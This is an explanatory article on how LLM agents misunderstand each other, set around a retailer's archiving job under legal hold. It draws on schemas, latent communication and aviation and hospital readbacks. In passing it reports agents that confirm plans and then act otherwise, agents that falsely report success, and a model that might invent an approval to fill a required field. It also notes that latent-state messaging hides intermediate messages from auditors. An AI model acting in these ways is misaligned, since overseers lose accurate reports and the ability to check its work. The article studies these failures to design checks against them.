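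The newest version of MCP gives the model more to keep track of. It removes sessions, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), so a server no longer links one call to the next by itself. A tool that creates something, such as a shopping basket, returns an identifier that the model must include in later calls. An identifier that doesn't exist should produce an error, which is an improvement on a vague reference to "the basket". But Mazumder and colleagues found that agents lose identifiers too, especially where several branches of work meet, and a wrong identifier would not produce an error if it belonged to another of the same user's baskets.

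### A valid request that breaks the legal hold

Suppose the retailer's developer no longer accepts one-line instructions. The planner has to fill in a form with an action, a date, a scope and an approval, and software checks it before the worker sees it. The planner sends this:

```json
{
  "action": "move_to_cheaper_storage",
  "no_order_since": "2021-10-31",
  "complete_by": "2026-10-31",
  "scope": "all_matching_records",
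  "approved_by": "customer-database-manager"
}
```

The form removes most of the ambiguity in the original sentence. The first three fields give "archive", "old" and "soon" one reading each, and "probably" is dropped because it has no field. If both agents read the field names the same way, the form reduces the sentence's 81 possible readings to one.

A planner that tries to enter "soon" as the date gets an error. MCP has two kinds of error, and clients should pass this kind back to the model. These errors describe the problem, such as a date in the wrong format, so that the model can correct it and try again. To do so, the planner has to work out when the monthly bill is due, which it could leave out of the original sentence.

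The request still moves all 40,000 records, including the 300 under legal hold, though every field is valid.

| Field | What software can reject | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| `complete_by` | "soon", or 31 February | The right date, read as the day to start |
| `scope` | Any value outside the permitted list | "All matching records", when 300 of them should stay |
| `approved_by` | An empty field, or a person who doesn't exist | The manager, when only the lawyers can release held records |

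The manager did ask for the job, so the planner filled in the approval field truthfully if `approved_by` means "who wanted this done". The developer may instead have meant "who has confirmed that the company may do this". A name such as `legal_release_by` would make the second meaning clear, but only a developer who had thought of legal holds would choose it.

A required field can also lead a model to invent an answer. If the planner has no approval but can't submit the form without one, it might enter the manager's name. The field should therefore accept a value such as "not requested". The sales database of Ma and colleagues had no such value for a discount nobody had requested.

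A person might not catch the mistake either. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends, but does not require, that someone always be able to refuse a tool call and that the client ask for confirmation before sensitive operations. But a manager who sees the request above in a confirmation window has no reason to refuse it, because it doesn't mention the hold.

The server that carries out the request is better placed to stop a misunderstanding from causing harm. It must validate its inputs, and the specification lets it return errors based on a company's own rules as well as on formats. If the retailer recorded its legal holds in the database, the archive tool could look up all 40,000 records and reply that 300 of them are on hold. A server may also offer each caller only the tools it has permission to use. A worker with no permission to delete would never see the deletion tool, so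 it could misread "archive" as "delete" without deleting anything. These measures rely on recorded data and permissions, so they work however the model reads the message.

### Do more fields help?

Fixed fields helped in one experiment but showed no clear benefit in another. In tests by Sun and colleagues, compression weakened far fewer blockers when the model had to keep four fixed fields, and the executors then took no forbidden actions. When Ma and colleagues added four fields to their sales database, agents sent slightly more false emails to the customer, though the difference was small enough to be chance.

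Sun and colleagues used fields for the information that the next agent's decision depended on, such as whether to stop and who could lift the restriction. They could choose these fields well because they had designed the tasks. Ma and colleagues suspect that agents treated filled-in fields as a substitute for checking. If so, a form can make an unverified claim look more reliable than the same claim in a sentence. Both experiments suggest that the choice of fields matters more than their number, but neither tested schemas on ordinary office work, where nobody knows in advance which condition will matter.

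Forcing a model to write in a fixed format may also affect how well it reasons. Developers can restrict the model at each step to tokens that keep the output valid, so the result always parses. But the model writes from left to right. If the first field is `scope` and the last is `reason`, the model has to choose a scope before explaining why, unless it was able to reason beforehand. Its reason may then only justify the choice it has already made.

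Developers can avoid this by putting the reason first, or by having the model work in plain text and fill in the form afterwards. With the second option, the model has to rewrite its own conclusions, and a condition can get lost in that step, as it can between agents. If the plain text says "all inactive customers except those the lawyers flagged" and the form has no field for exceptions, the model has nowhere to put the exception. A free-text field for anything that doesn't fit could hold it, but ordinary software couldn't check what it says.

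### Routines that agents agree on themselves

The designer of a fixed schema has to foresee what people will need to say, as the designers of the old ontologies did. Some newer protocols let agents negotiate a schema as they run. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* classified nine protocols and found two that do this, while most offer several ready-made schemas.

The taxonomy also describes a three-way trade-off, identified by Marro and colleagues, between versatility (supporting many types of message), efficiency (using little computing and network traffic) and portability (being easy for any agent to adopt). No protocol can maximize all three. Free text is versatile and portable, but a language model has to write and read every message. A fixed schema takes little computing to process but covers only the cases its designers expected.

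Agora, one of the nine protocols, mixes the two. Its agents use natural language for rare exchanges and negotiate a structured routine for frequent ones. If a free-text exchange costs *f*, an exchange that follows the routine costs *r*, and negotiating the routine costs *S*, then the routine pays for itself after

*n* = *S* / (*f* − *r*)

exchanges. With invented prices of 5 cents for free text, half a cent for the routine and 90 cents for the negotiation, the two agents break even after 20 exchanges. After 100, they have spent $1.40 instead of $5.

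Negotiating a routine can concentrate misunderstandings without reducing their expected number. Suppose that the worker misreads 4% of free-text requests, roughly the average rate that Yang and colleagues measured, and that its mistakes are independent. Over 100 requests, it does about four jobs wrong. If the planner and the worker instead negotiate a routine for these jobs in natural language, and the worker has the same 4% chance of misreading the agreement, the expected number of wrong jobs is still four. But there is now a 96% chance that none of the 100 jobs is wrong and a 4% chance that all of them are.

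The second pattern is easier to handle because the developer only has to check one agreement. They could run the routine on ten test records and see whether staff can still fetch them. Doing that for every free-text request would be impractical. The gain in accuracy therefore comes from the check, and two agents that negotiate a routine and start using it unsupervised work faster but are no more certain to have understood each other.

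A routine can also go out of date. If the planner and worker agreed on their fields in spring and the lawyers imposed the hold in autumn, the routine has no field for it. The planner would have to recognise that this month's job is unusual and go back to plain language. That takes the same judgement as mentioning the hold in the first place, and the planner has less occasion to use that judgement when a routine has worked for months.

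### Internal states instead of words

All these formats still require the sender to put its message into words or values. Zhou and colleagues objected that this step loses most of what is in the sender's internal state. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys 18 newer methods that skip this step, which it calls latent communication. In each, the sender passes on numbers from its own computation, and the receiver inserts them directly into its own.

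| What the sender passes on | What it contains | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | The numbers that represent a token before the model processes it | Compatible embeddings |
| Hidden state | The output of one of the model's layers for a token, which reflects the context it has read | Models with a similar architecture |
| Key-value cache | The working data that the model stores for every token it has read, at every layer | Models that share, or can be aligned to, a common internal space |

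CIPHER, one of the simplest methods in Liu's survey, sends a blend of embeddings, weighted by the probability the sender gave each possible token. The message therefore carries uncertainty that a sentence would leave out. If the planner rated "move" at 60% and "delete" at 40%, a written message would contain only one of the two words and look certain, while the blend would reflect both.

Sharing a key-value cache passes on the most information, because the receiver can continue as though it had read the sender's context itself. A worker that received the planner's cache would in effect have read the lawyers' email.

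Liu expresses the gain in bits. A token from a vocabulary of ordinary size can convey at most 15 to 17 bits. A hidden state typically consists of at least 4,096 numbers of 32 bits each, and Liu puts its raw capacity above 40,000 bits. This comparison overstates the hidden state's advantage, because the receiver may be able to use only a small part of that capacity. A written message also has more than one token, as Liu acknowledges.

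For the retailer, text has more than enough capacity. The roughly 2,500 bits that identify the 300 held records would in theory fit into about 160 tokens. Writing out the customer numbers would take perhaps a thousand, which is still a short message for a model. The planner's message failed because the planner didn't select the right fact. Sending the cache solves this by including everything, but so does sending the whole conversation as text, which some systems already offer. The cache mainly saves the receiver from processing that text again.

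Sending everything also fills the worker's context with material it doesn't need, and it would be dangerous between agents with different principals. The seller's agent that revealed its $350,000 reservation price did so in one careless sentence, but sending a cache of its context would have disclosed the price every time.

These methods also require the developer to have access to the internal computation of both sender and receiver, which openly published models allow and models behind a company's web service generally don't. Some need extra training to make one model's numbers usable by another. Liu recommends latent communication only when the agents are tightly coupled, no user needs to see the message, the models share an internal space, and speed is a pressing constraint. Text remains better when people must oversee the exchange or when the agents belong to different organisations.

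It is uncertain how much exchanging internal states would reduce misreading. Liu argues that it avoids the mismatches that arise when agents use a term differently. That is plausible for two copies of one model with the same instructions. But if the worker's instructions define "archive" as "export, then purge", the worker has to combine that definition with the planner's state, and the conflict remains. Liu also warns against ranking the published results, because the studies use different models, hardware, baselines and definitions of delay.

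The people who supervise the system lose the most. A written exchange doubles as a log, and both the Berkeley annotators and Shekkizhar and colleagues relied on such logs to work out what had gone wrong. Liu describes a compromise that the field has moved towards, in which agents give final answers and justifications in natural language but signal each other through internal states. Users could still read the final output, but agents mostly lose conditions in the intermediate messages, so the compromise would hide the messages an investigator most needs. If the retailer's night agent moved the 300 held records, the auditor could read the final report, but the plan that left out the hold would be an array of numbers.

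## Which habits of pilots, controllers and hospital teams would help agents?

Message formats let a receiver act without showing how it has understood the task. Pilots, air traffic controllers and hospital staff also instruct people who can't see what they see, but their routines include a way for the receiver to show its understanding. In a readback, the receiver repeats the essential content of a message so that the sender can correct any mistakes. Researchers have measured how often these routines fail and, in hospitals, how much harm they seem to prevent.

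### Fixed phrases over the radio

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for civil flying, requires pilots and controllers to use its standard phrases where they exist, and plain language only when no standard phrase will do. One example in its *Manual of Radiotelephony* (2007) is "line up and wait", which tells a crew to enter the runway and stay there. Pilots learn that this doesn't allow them to take off.

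Fixed phrases lower the risk of misunderstanding and make a mistaken readback easier to notice, according to *Standard Phraseology* (2026) on SKYbrary, an online reference on aviation safety. When only the call sign, runway and altitude can vary, a listener knows where to expect a mistake. For situations that nobody foresaw, All Clear's *ICAO Phraseology Reference Guide* tells users to be ready with short, clear plain language.

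Word order matters too. When a crew may enter the runway only after another aircraft has passed, the *Manual on the Prevention of Runway Incursions* requires the controller to give the condition before the instruction, as in "behind DC9 on short final, line up behind". A crew that hears only the first half of this message has not yet heard permission to enter the runway.

The crew then reads the instruction back, and the controller listens for differences, a step called the hearback. AVweb's *Misheard Mistakes* describes a case where a controller tells a pilot to descend to 4,000 feet, the pilot reads back 3,000, and the controller doesn't notice. The pilot descends into another aircraft's altitude. The article, written from the controller's side, blames the controller, because the US rulebook makes controllers responsible for catching a wrong readback. The pilot believes the readback was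 right, so only the controller can find the error.

### "We are now at take-off"

On 27 March 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on a foggy runway at Los Rodeos airport in Tenerife, killing 583 people. A KLM aircraft had lined up at one end of the runway while a Pan Am aircraft was still taxiing on it. The controller gave the KLM crew a route clearance, which tells a crew where to fly after take-off but doesn't permit them to take off. The clearance included the words "right turn after take-off". The KLM first officer read it back and added, "we are now at take-off", as his captain began to accelerate.

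The controller took this to mean that the aircraft was in position. He answered "OK", paused, and told the KLM crew to stand by. At the same moment the Pan Am crew radioed that they were still on the runway. The two transmissions interfered, and the KLM crew could make out little after "OK".

The KLM crew's readback confirmed the route, but the misunderstanding was about permission to take off, which the controller had not given and the crew had not asked him to confirm. The first officer added a phrase that could be understood in two ways, and the controller's "OK" fitted both. Fog, radio interference and the captain's hurry also contributed, so better wording alone might not have prevented the accident.

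Crews and controllers now say "take-off" only when the controller clears an aircraft to take off or cancels that clearance. At other times they say "departure" or "airborne", according to a Nordian radio course for pilots. The retailer's developer could copy this rule by reserving "delete" for instructions to delete something or to cancel a deletion. Software could then refuse any deletion unless the planner's message contained the word, so the agents wouldn't have to remember the rule as pilots do.

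### How often readbacks go wrong

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has studied recordings of radio traffic since the 1990s. *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) covered aircraft travelling between airports, and *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) covered aircraft near them. Across these and similar studies, pilots made about one readback error per hour on each radio frequency.

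Later research on approach traffic alone had much worse results than the earlier studies. Errors occurred in 6% of readbacks, and controllers missed 92% of those errors. At those rates, about one readback in 18 would contain an error that nobody corrected. Different methods of analysis may explain much of the difference between the studies. Most of the missed errors must also have been harmless, or accidents would be far more common. Even so, the hearback, in which the controller checks the readback, seems less reliable than the readback itself.

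Pilots also don't always give a full readback. In approach traffic, they gave a full readback with a complete call sign in about 37% of transmissions in the mid-1990s and in 61% in 2004. Headings and radio frequency changes caused the most errors in both periods. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009) cite field and laboratory studies from the 1990s that found more readback errors as controllers' messages became more complex.

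### SBAR, I-PASS and closed loops

At the end of a shift, a hospital doctor hands patients over to a colleague who may never have met them. Hospitals use checklists to set what the two must cover. One of these, SBAR, stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. A nurse phoning a doctor might say that a patient's blood pressure has dropped sharply, that he had bowel surgery this morning, that she thinks he is bleeding, and that the doctor should come now. The recommendation keeps the doctor from mistaking her request for a report.

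I-PASS is a longer routine for handing over patients:

| Part | What the hospital doctor gives | What the planner could give |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | Staff can undo the move, but the company can't undo a broken legal hold |
| Patient summary | History, current state and plans | 40,000 customers have not ordered in five years, and the lawyers have put 300 of them on hold |
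| Action list | What the next doctor has to do | Move 39,700 records before the monthly bill |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might go wrong and what to do then | If a held record turns up, leave it in place and report it |
| Synthesis by receiver | The next doctor sums up the case, and the first one corrects it | The worker states its plan, and the planner corrects it |

Closed-loop communication applies the last step to a single order. A team leader asks a named nurse to give a drug at a certain dose, the nurse repeats the drug and the dose, and the leader confirms. The nurse usually also reports when the patient has had the drug.

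### Did the hospital routines reduce harm?

The main evidence for I-PASS comes from *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), a study of nine hospitals in the United States and Canada that train paediatricians. The researchers counted errors at each hospital for six months, spent six months introducing I-PASS, and counted again for six months at the same time of year. Research nurses looked for incidents in the records of 10,740 admissions. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing whether it came from before or after the change.

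| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Harm that doctors could have prevented | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that doctors could not have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, while the figures in the last two rows did not change significantly. The lack of change in the third row is reassuring. A better handoff shouldn't affect harm that nobody could have prevented, and a general drop in reporting would probably have lowered that figure too. Doctors spent 2.5 minutes per patient on the spoken handoff, compared with 2.4 before.

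The study had no control hospitals, and the nurses who collected the data knew which period they were in. The two doctors who classified incidents agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.47). Besides the checklist, the hospitals gave residents (doctors in training) a two-hour workshop and a role-play session, senior doctors watched them and gave feedback, and each hospital ran a campaign with posters and a logo. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the readback from that of the training or the posters. Handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six, so a more complete message evidently doesn't guarantee a better result.

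Later studies mostly support these findings, but their measurements are weaker. ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022) describes a programme in 32 hospitals, most of them treating adults. Major harmful events linked to handoffs fell from 1.7 to 0.9 per doctor per year, but residents reported these events themselves in a survey that only 58.6% answered. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) covers 705 written handoffs. Eight of nine targeted items were still better after 18 months, but readmissions and urinary infections did not change significantly.

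*Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review by the US government health research agency AHRQ, covers studies published from 2013 to mid-2024. It rates the evidence that I-PASS improves patients' outcomes as moderate certainty and the evidence for SBAR as low certainty. One earlier review it covers found no benefit in a third of the SBAR studies. Another found ten controlled trials of SBAR that measured patients' outcomes, but none also measured whether messages became clearer or whether staff followed the routine. Those trials therefore can't show whether clearer messages caused any improvement in outcomes.

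Keeping the habit going is the hardest part. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff*, a report on a hospital project, calls this the most evident limitation of I-PASS and cites a 2016 study in which a built-in electronic form raised compliance from 73% to 96%. The report's remedy of building the habit into software suits agents well, because the software that runs them can block a tool call until the required step is done.

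### Four habits and the errors they catch

Aviation and medicine both limit the words people may use, require messages to include certain content, and require the receiver to confirm the message and the sender to check the confirmation. These habits address different faults. Chu and Shen, who measured the benefit of asking before answering, divide successful communication between agents into three requirements: the format must be able to hold the needed information, the sender must select it, and the receiver must use it correctly. Requiring certain content helps the sender select the right information. Confirmation shows how the receiver is about to use the message, and checking it lets the sender correct mistakes.

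In the nine-hospital study, reviewers counted a to-do list as present only if it listed tasks or stated that there was nothing to do. A doctor who expected no complications had to write that down too. Otherwise, a blank could mean either "none" or "I forgot". The retailer's message format could have an exceptions field that must be filled in, if only with "none". The planner could still write "none" wrongly, but the field would give it a reason to think about the lawyers' email first.

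The value of confirmation depends on what kind of mistake the receiver makes. Let *m* be the chance that the receiver gets the message wrong, *v* the chance that a readback makes the mistake visible, and *h* the chance that the sender then notices. The share of messages that stay wrong is

*m* × (1 − *v* × *h*)

A pilot's typical mistake is to mishear or misremember a number. Repeating the number reveals the mistake, so *v* is close to 1. Agents receive text exactly as written, and their typical mistake is to misinterpret it. Repeating the words doesn't reveal that mistake, so *v* is close to 0. Repetition works in aviation because pilots and controllers have already learned in training what phrases like "line up and wait" mean.

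The table uses a misreading rate of 4%, close to the average that Yang and colleagues measured. The values of *v* and *h* are invented, except the last, which matches the performance of the controllers who caught only 8% of wrong readbacks.

| Type of confirmation | *v* | *h* | Messages still misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-for-word repetition | 0 | any | 4.0% |
| Plan in the receiver's own words, careful sender | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1% |
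| Plan in the receiver's own words, careless sender | 0.9 | 0.08 | 3.7% |

### The planner's message, read back

Suppose the worker has to confirm the planner's sentence before changing the database. Repeating the sentence would show that the worker had received it, but not that the worker had understood it.

A more useful readback gives the planned action, its scope, and the conditions under which the worker will stop:

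> Tonight I will move the records of 40,000 customers who have not ordered since 31 October 2021 to cheaper storage. I will delete nothing, and staff will still be able to fetch every record. I know of no records that must stay where they are. I will stop if the count is not 40,000 or if the database rejects a record.

Like the form with fixed fields, a readback settles what "archive", "old" and "soon" mean, but the scope is harder to settle. The planner's query returned 40,000 customers and the worker plans to move 40,000, so a planner that only compares the two figures will approve the plan. The planner has to compare the readback with everything else it has read, including the email about the 300 accounts.

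The third sentence of the readback makes that more likely. A worker can't name an exception it hasn't been told about, but it can state that it knows of none. The planner would then have in its context both a false statement about exceptions and the email that contradicts it. When it wrote its original message, nothing prompted it to consider the email. Models are much better at judging a question ambiguous when asked than at raising the ambiguity themselves, so the planner may well do better when it has a statement to check. No experiment has tested this for omitted conditions.

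The stop conditions guard against errors that the readback misses. If the company's lawyers have locked the 300 records, the database will reject the operation and the worker will stop, even if the planner approved the wrong plan.

The planner must also answer the readback. In *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications*, Hildebrandt (2026) designs a shared workspace for agents and staff at a nuclear power plant. An agent that has timed out can look like one that has no objection, so he wants agents to send an explicit "pass" when they have nothing to add. Likewise, the retailer's worker shouldn't treat silence as approval. Hildebrandt also points out that an agent acts on a snapshot, and the situation may change while it writes. If the lawyers impose another hold an hour after the planner approves the plan, the approval is out of date. Approvals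 should therefore expire after a set time, so that the worker has to ask again.

### What people have tried with agents

Some developers have already copied the radio rules. The *Intercom* documentation for ATC, an open-source tool that coordinates coding agents, requires every message to name the recipient, the sender and the part of the code the sender is working on. The receiver must read back any safety-critical message, especially one that hands over control.

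Measurements are much rarer. Published experiments from 2025 and 2026 have mostly changed what the sender writes. *Facts Without Rules* (2026), for example, compares five kinds of handoff across 36 scenarios, from an open-ended summary to a form with typed fields, but none asks the receiver to confirm anything. The handoffs with fixed fields that Sun and colleagues tested don't either, so their result supports required content but not readback.

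Two other experiments involve agents that take over half-finished programming work. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupt a coding agent, freeze its files, and study how much work its successor must do to rediscover what the first agent knew. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) has Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 continue each other's work. In one condition, the successor reads the full record and writes the summary itself, much as the receiving doctor does in the last step of I-PASS. However, the first agent never checks this summary. If the successor misunderstands the record, the summary will repeat the mistake.

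A closer match to a readback, though with a person as the listener, comes from *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026). Its system translates a user's request into a formula that states exactly what has to be true and when. It then translates the formula back into ordinary language, and the user accepts it or asks for a change. In one example, a user wants a projector room's blackout blind to stay closed for the next five minutes. The small model Qwen2.5-3B wrote

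F<sub>[0,300]</sub> blind_closed

where F means "at some point" and the numbers are seconds. The back-translation stated that the blind would be closed at some point within 300 seconds. The user objected, and the model replaced F with G, which means "throughout". The user accepted the second version.

The readback caught this error because the system produced it from the formula. If the model had instead repeated the user's request, it would have promised to keep the blind closed for five minutes, and the formula would still have allowed the blind to open after a second. The retailer's worker could similarly write its database query, count the records it selects without changing them, and describe the result to the planner. If the worker had compared the list of 300 with the wrong column, the count would be 40,000 instead of 39,700, so this kind of readback can reveal some execution failures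 as well as misreadings. It works only if the description follows the query closely, and a model that knows what the user wanted may describe that instead of what the query does.

Asking an agent whether it has understood is a poor way to check that it has. In *CollabSim* (2026), agents rated at every turn how confident they were that the team shared an understanding of the task. In one task with limited communication, outcome scores ranged from 0.04 for Llama 4 to 0.56 for Claude 4.6, while average confidence stayed between 0.88 and 0.99 for all four models. A planner learns little from a worker's "yes, understood", just as the Tenerife crew learned little from "OK".

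### Confirming one thing and doing another

A correct readback doesn't guarantee that the agent will carry out the instruction. Coding agents have told each other their plans and then not followed them, and reasoning-action mismatch was among the most common labels in the Berkeley traces. A pilot can also read back 4,000 feet and level off at 3,000, but the controller can see the altitude on radar. The planner likewise needs a way to check what other agents do without relying on what they say.

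One way is to have the software carry out the plan that the agents confirmed. In *GenCoord* (2026), two agents with different private information divide up physical tasks. They may discuss the work freely, but nothing they say in the discussion is binding. To make a proposal, an agent submits a task list for each agent between special markers. The software makes the agreement final only after the other agent accepts that proposal or submits a matching one. For the retailer, the software could save the approved query and let the worker run only that query.

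Another way is to check afterwards. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes software that tracks an agent's progress outside its prompt. A step counts as done only when the agent produces a valid receipt, such as the result of a tool call with the current work order number. The tracker ignores old receipts and an agent's written claim that it has finished. The worker's report "I have archived the records" would not close the job, but a database record showing 39,700 moved and none deleted would.

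Confirmations have to come from a reliable source. *RECEIPT* (2026) studies commands that stop to ask the user a question, such as whether to overwrite a file. When the software around the agent gave such commands no way to get an answer, 11.5% of the tested cases ended with a report of success even though the command had not done what the agent asked. Its remedy is a tool that shows the agent the program's actual state. Across five models, the tool cut false successes from 34 to 9 and used 24.4% fewer tokens than an ordinary terminal.

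### When the listener makes the same mistake

A hearback fails if the listener shares the speaker's misreading, which is especially likely when both are copies of one model. In *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), the checker for some subtasks uses the same model and tools as the agent that did the work. Such a checker can catch slips and missing steps, but it is much less likely to catch a misreading of a word such as "archive".

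The paper also uses checks written as ordinary code, which return the exact condition that failed. A check that counts how many of the 300 held records are still in the live database doesn't depend on how anyone interprets "archive". But an agent that doesn't know about the hold won't write that check.

Aviation avoids part of this problem because pilot and controller have different information. The controller has the radar picture and the positions of the other aircraft, and the pilot has the instruments. For agents, giving the checker different material to read probably matters more than running it on a different model. A different model that sees only the planner's sentence can question the word "archive" but can't know about the lawyers' email. A copy of the worker that has read the manager's request and the email can catch both mistakes, unless it interprets them as the worker would.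 The planner is usually the natural checker, since it wrote the request and has seen the material it was based on.

### What a readback costs

The worker's readback takes about 80 tokens, but the planner has to process its own context again to check it. With 100,000 tokens of context and an invented price of $2 per million tokens, each check costs about 20 cents. If 4% of messages are misread and a readback fixes 72% of misreadings, as in the table's careful case, it prevents a mistake in 2.9% of jobs and pays for itself when a mistake would cost more than about $7. The worker shouldn't ask for approval of its file names, where a wrong guess costs $1. For a record under legal hold, where a mistake costs $10,000, the readback saves about $288 on average. If the planner missed 92% of errors, as the controllers did, the threshold would rise to roughly $70, and the legal hold would still justify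 a readback.

Aviation's readback rules are likewise strictest where a misunderstanding could do the most damage. As with clarifying questions, a developer can require readbacks before certain types of action, such as deleting data, spending money or sending anything outside the company, whether or not the worker is unsure.

Some systems also need a redesign before agents can use readbacks. A subagent that returns only one final message can't pause mid-run for approval. The developer can split the job between two workers. The first has read-only access to the database and returns its plan as its final message. After the planner corrects the plan, the second worker carries it out. The second worker starts fresh and could also misread the plan, so the approval should include the exact query as well as the description. The extra run uses more tokens and time, and the planner has to stay available,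 which is a burden if it has 20 workers.

The planner's answer should repeat the correction in full. "Approved, except for the accounts on hold" would again leave it unclear which accounts those are. "Move 39,700 records; leave the 300 in this list where they are, and only the lawyers may release them" specifies how many records to move, which ones to leave and who may release them. The worker should read that back too before it starts.
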